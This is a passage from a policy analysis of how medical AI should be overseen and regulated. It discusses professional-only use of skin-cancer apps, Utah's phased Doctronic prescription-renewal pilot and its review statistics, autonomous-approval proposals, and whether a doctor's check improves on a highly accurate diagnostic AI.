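A regulator could allow only professionals to use a skin-cancer AI. The makers of DERM already limit its use in this way by supplying it to healthcare organisations. The professional can examine the patient, ask about family history and look at the rest of the skin. Of all the arrangements, this one gives the person checking the output the most information.

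If only licensed professionals may use mole apps, every check requires an appointment, and some people will not get one. A licence also doesn't guarantee that its holder is competent to assess skin cancer, and people can still show a mole to a general chatbot. The case for a restriction is therefore strongest where a wrong output can do serious harm, most people can reach a professional, and no unrestricted product gives a similar answer.

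### Approving a system as autonomous

A regulator could instead approve a system to work without human review of individual outputs, and drop the claim that the user oversees it. The manufacturer would then have to show that the system is safe enough without counting on anyone to catch its errors, as the makers of public defibrillators already do. The AI Act makes this difficult in the EU, because it requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems while they are in use.

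Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy for clinical AI. The crucial boundary is between a system that prepares an action for a person to authorise and one that can act without a person authorising each case. They would require evidence from the setting where the system is used, and controls that suspend or reduce its powers if the conditions supporting them fail. Their scale suits software that places orders or changes treatment. The mole app would probably rank near the bottom because it only gives advice, even though nobody qualified sees a "harmless" label before the man relies on it.

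Utah is testing automated prescription renewals step by step. Since January 2026, patients have been able to request renewals for about 190 medicines from Doctronic, an AI service. They answer questions and pay $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Utah officials waived the requirements that prevented AI from handling prescriptions, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

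The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out the safeguards. The AI may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a human review. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, clinicians review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the third they check random samples. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a less strict second phase, in which the company will check 10% of cases.

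Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. In every 100 cases, the AI recommended renewal in 72, and the first physician to review them agreed in about 66. A second physician reviewed the rest, leaving about two renewals that neither considered appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the other 28 cases, and physicians agreed with about 19 of those decisions and found about nine overly cautious. The system's mistakes were mostly on the safe side. However, one of its founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, which would probably also make it approve more of the wrong ones.

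Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments from information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the physician might not know about it either. Nonalgorithmic reports that researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* raised a related concern. Some of the medicines require blood tests for safe use, but public documents do not show that the system can see laboratory results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," the researchers write. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records.

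Later state data obtained by journalists show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter, between January and September. These figures must count something different from the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal, and may include requests that patients abandoned. In 13 of the renewals under review, two physicians both disagreed with the AI about safety. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

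Doctronic reports no adverse events. Even if none of 600 renewals caused serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about one in 200. More importantly, on 4 November Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. The lack of reported harm is therefore evidence about the AI under a physician's supervision, and Utah does not yet know how it performs without that supervision.

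In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) also objected, arguing that a renewal often requires judging whether the patient's condition has changed. The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was reviewing every decision, which is the safeguard that the later phases are meant to remove. It described the random samples of the third phase as continued clinical oversight. Under Utah's November draft, checking a sample is not meaningful review, so the third phase would count as autonomous operation, which the draft would allow only under a temporary agreement with regular audits.

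Utah is already extending the approach. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three more pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. One of them, Nolla's, starts with physician oversight in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would go much further by having states license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). If a state did not decide within 90 days, the company would receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. Approval for autonomous use is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and an automatic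 licence would remove the check that users supposedly provide without requiring a regulator to review the evidence.

### Whether a doctor's check would improve the result

A doctor's check is of doubtful value if the AI is much better than the doctor at the task. In a study that *Science* published on 22 October 2026, Microsoft had its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians work through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the AI was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reports 80% for the AI and 47% for the physicians.

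The override test is harder to pass when there are many possible answers, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. If *g* is the share of rejected wrong diagnoses that the doctor replaces with the right one, the doctor's overrides improve accuracy only if

*d*/*f* > *a*/((1 − *a*)*g*)

where *a* is the AI's accuracy, and *d* and *f* are the shares of wrong and right diagnoses that the doctor rejects. Suppose doctors find the right diagnosis as often in these cases as they did overall. On the very hard cases, they would have to be about 14 times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one. On the emergency cases, the ratio would be about 8.5. Their success on the cases that the AI gets wrong could be higher or lower than their average, which would change both figures.

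The study compares doctors with the AI but does not measure how well doctors check its output. A reviewer can also prevent harm without knowing the right diagnosis, such as by stopping a drug the patient is allergic to. A specialist might do better than the generalists in the study. The AI also received reliable answers to whatever it asked in the simulated cases, whereas Bean and colleagues found that people at home leave out important symptoms. A doctor who examines the patient and takes a careful history may therefore contribute more than one who only reads the AI's conclusion.

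The study therefore gives reason to doubt that routine second-guessing by generalists would help on cases like these, but it doesn't show that every check by a doctor is useless. It gives more reason to doubt that a patient could do the second-guessing.

### The case for leaving authority with the user

The man with the mole has a strong claim to decide for himself. It is his body, and he may reasonably prefer a quick, imperfect answer to a month's wait. He may not want a stranger to see his photographs or an insurer to store them, and an app that runs entirely on his phone can avoid both. Professional review would also raise the price, which matters most to people who cannot afford a doctor.

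Some of those people would otherwise get no advice. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello points out that many patients face cost or travel barriers to seeing a physician, that rural shortages of clinicians are growing, and that prescribers are not paid for renewals requested by email. She concludes that the Utah pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis". Requiring a doctor's sign-off for every AI product would preserve the shortage that these products are meant to relieve.

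The app's effect depends on what people would do without it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 40 of 100 people with melanomas would see a doctor without the app. The app labels 90 of the melanomas "suspicious" and 72 of those people go, while everyone with a "harmless" label stays at home. The app has raised the number who see a doctor by 32, although nobody has caught any of its errors. But about four of the ten people with a "harmless" label would have gone without the app, and it has made things worse for them. If 95 of the 100 would have gone anyway, the app could only reduce the total, because at most the 90 people with a "suspicious" label would now go.

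These are good arguments for letting people use an imperfect product, but they do not show that the user checks it. A patient who consents to an operation accepts that the surgeon may make a mistake, but the hospital still has someone count the instruments. The man's consent may settle whether he is allowed to risk a missed melanoma, but it does not make the app less likely to miss one. His consent is also less informed than it appears if he believes his own vigilance protects him.

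One person can check an AI output while another decides what to do about it. A dermatologist can review the photograph and leave the man free to ignore the advice, so the review is compatible with respect for his autonomy. Review does raise concerns about privacy and cost, which a manufacturer could partly address by making it optional. The manufacturer would have to tell users who declined that no qualified person had looked at their result, and it could not count their consent as a safety measure.
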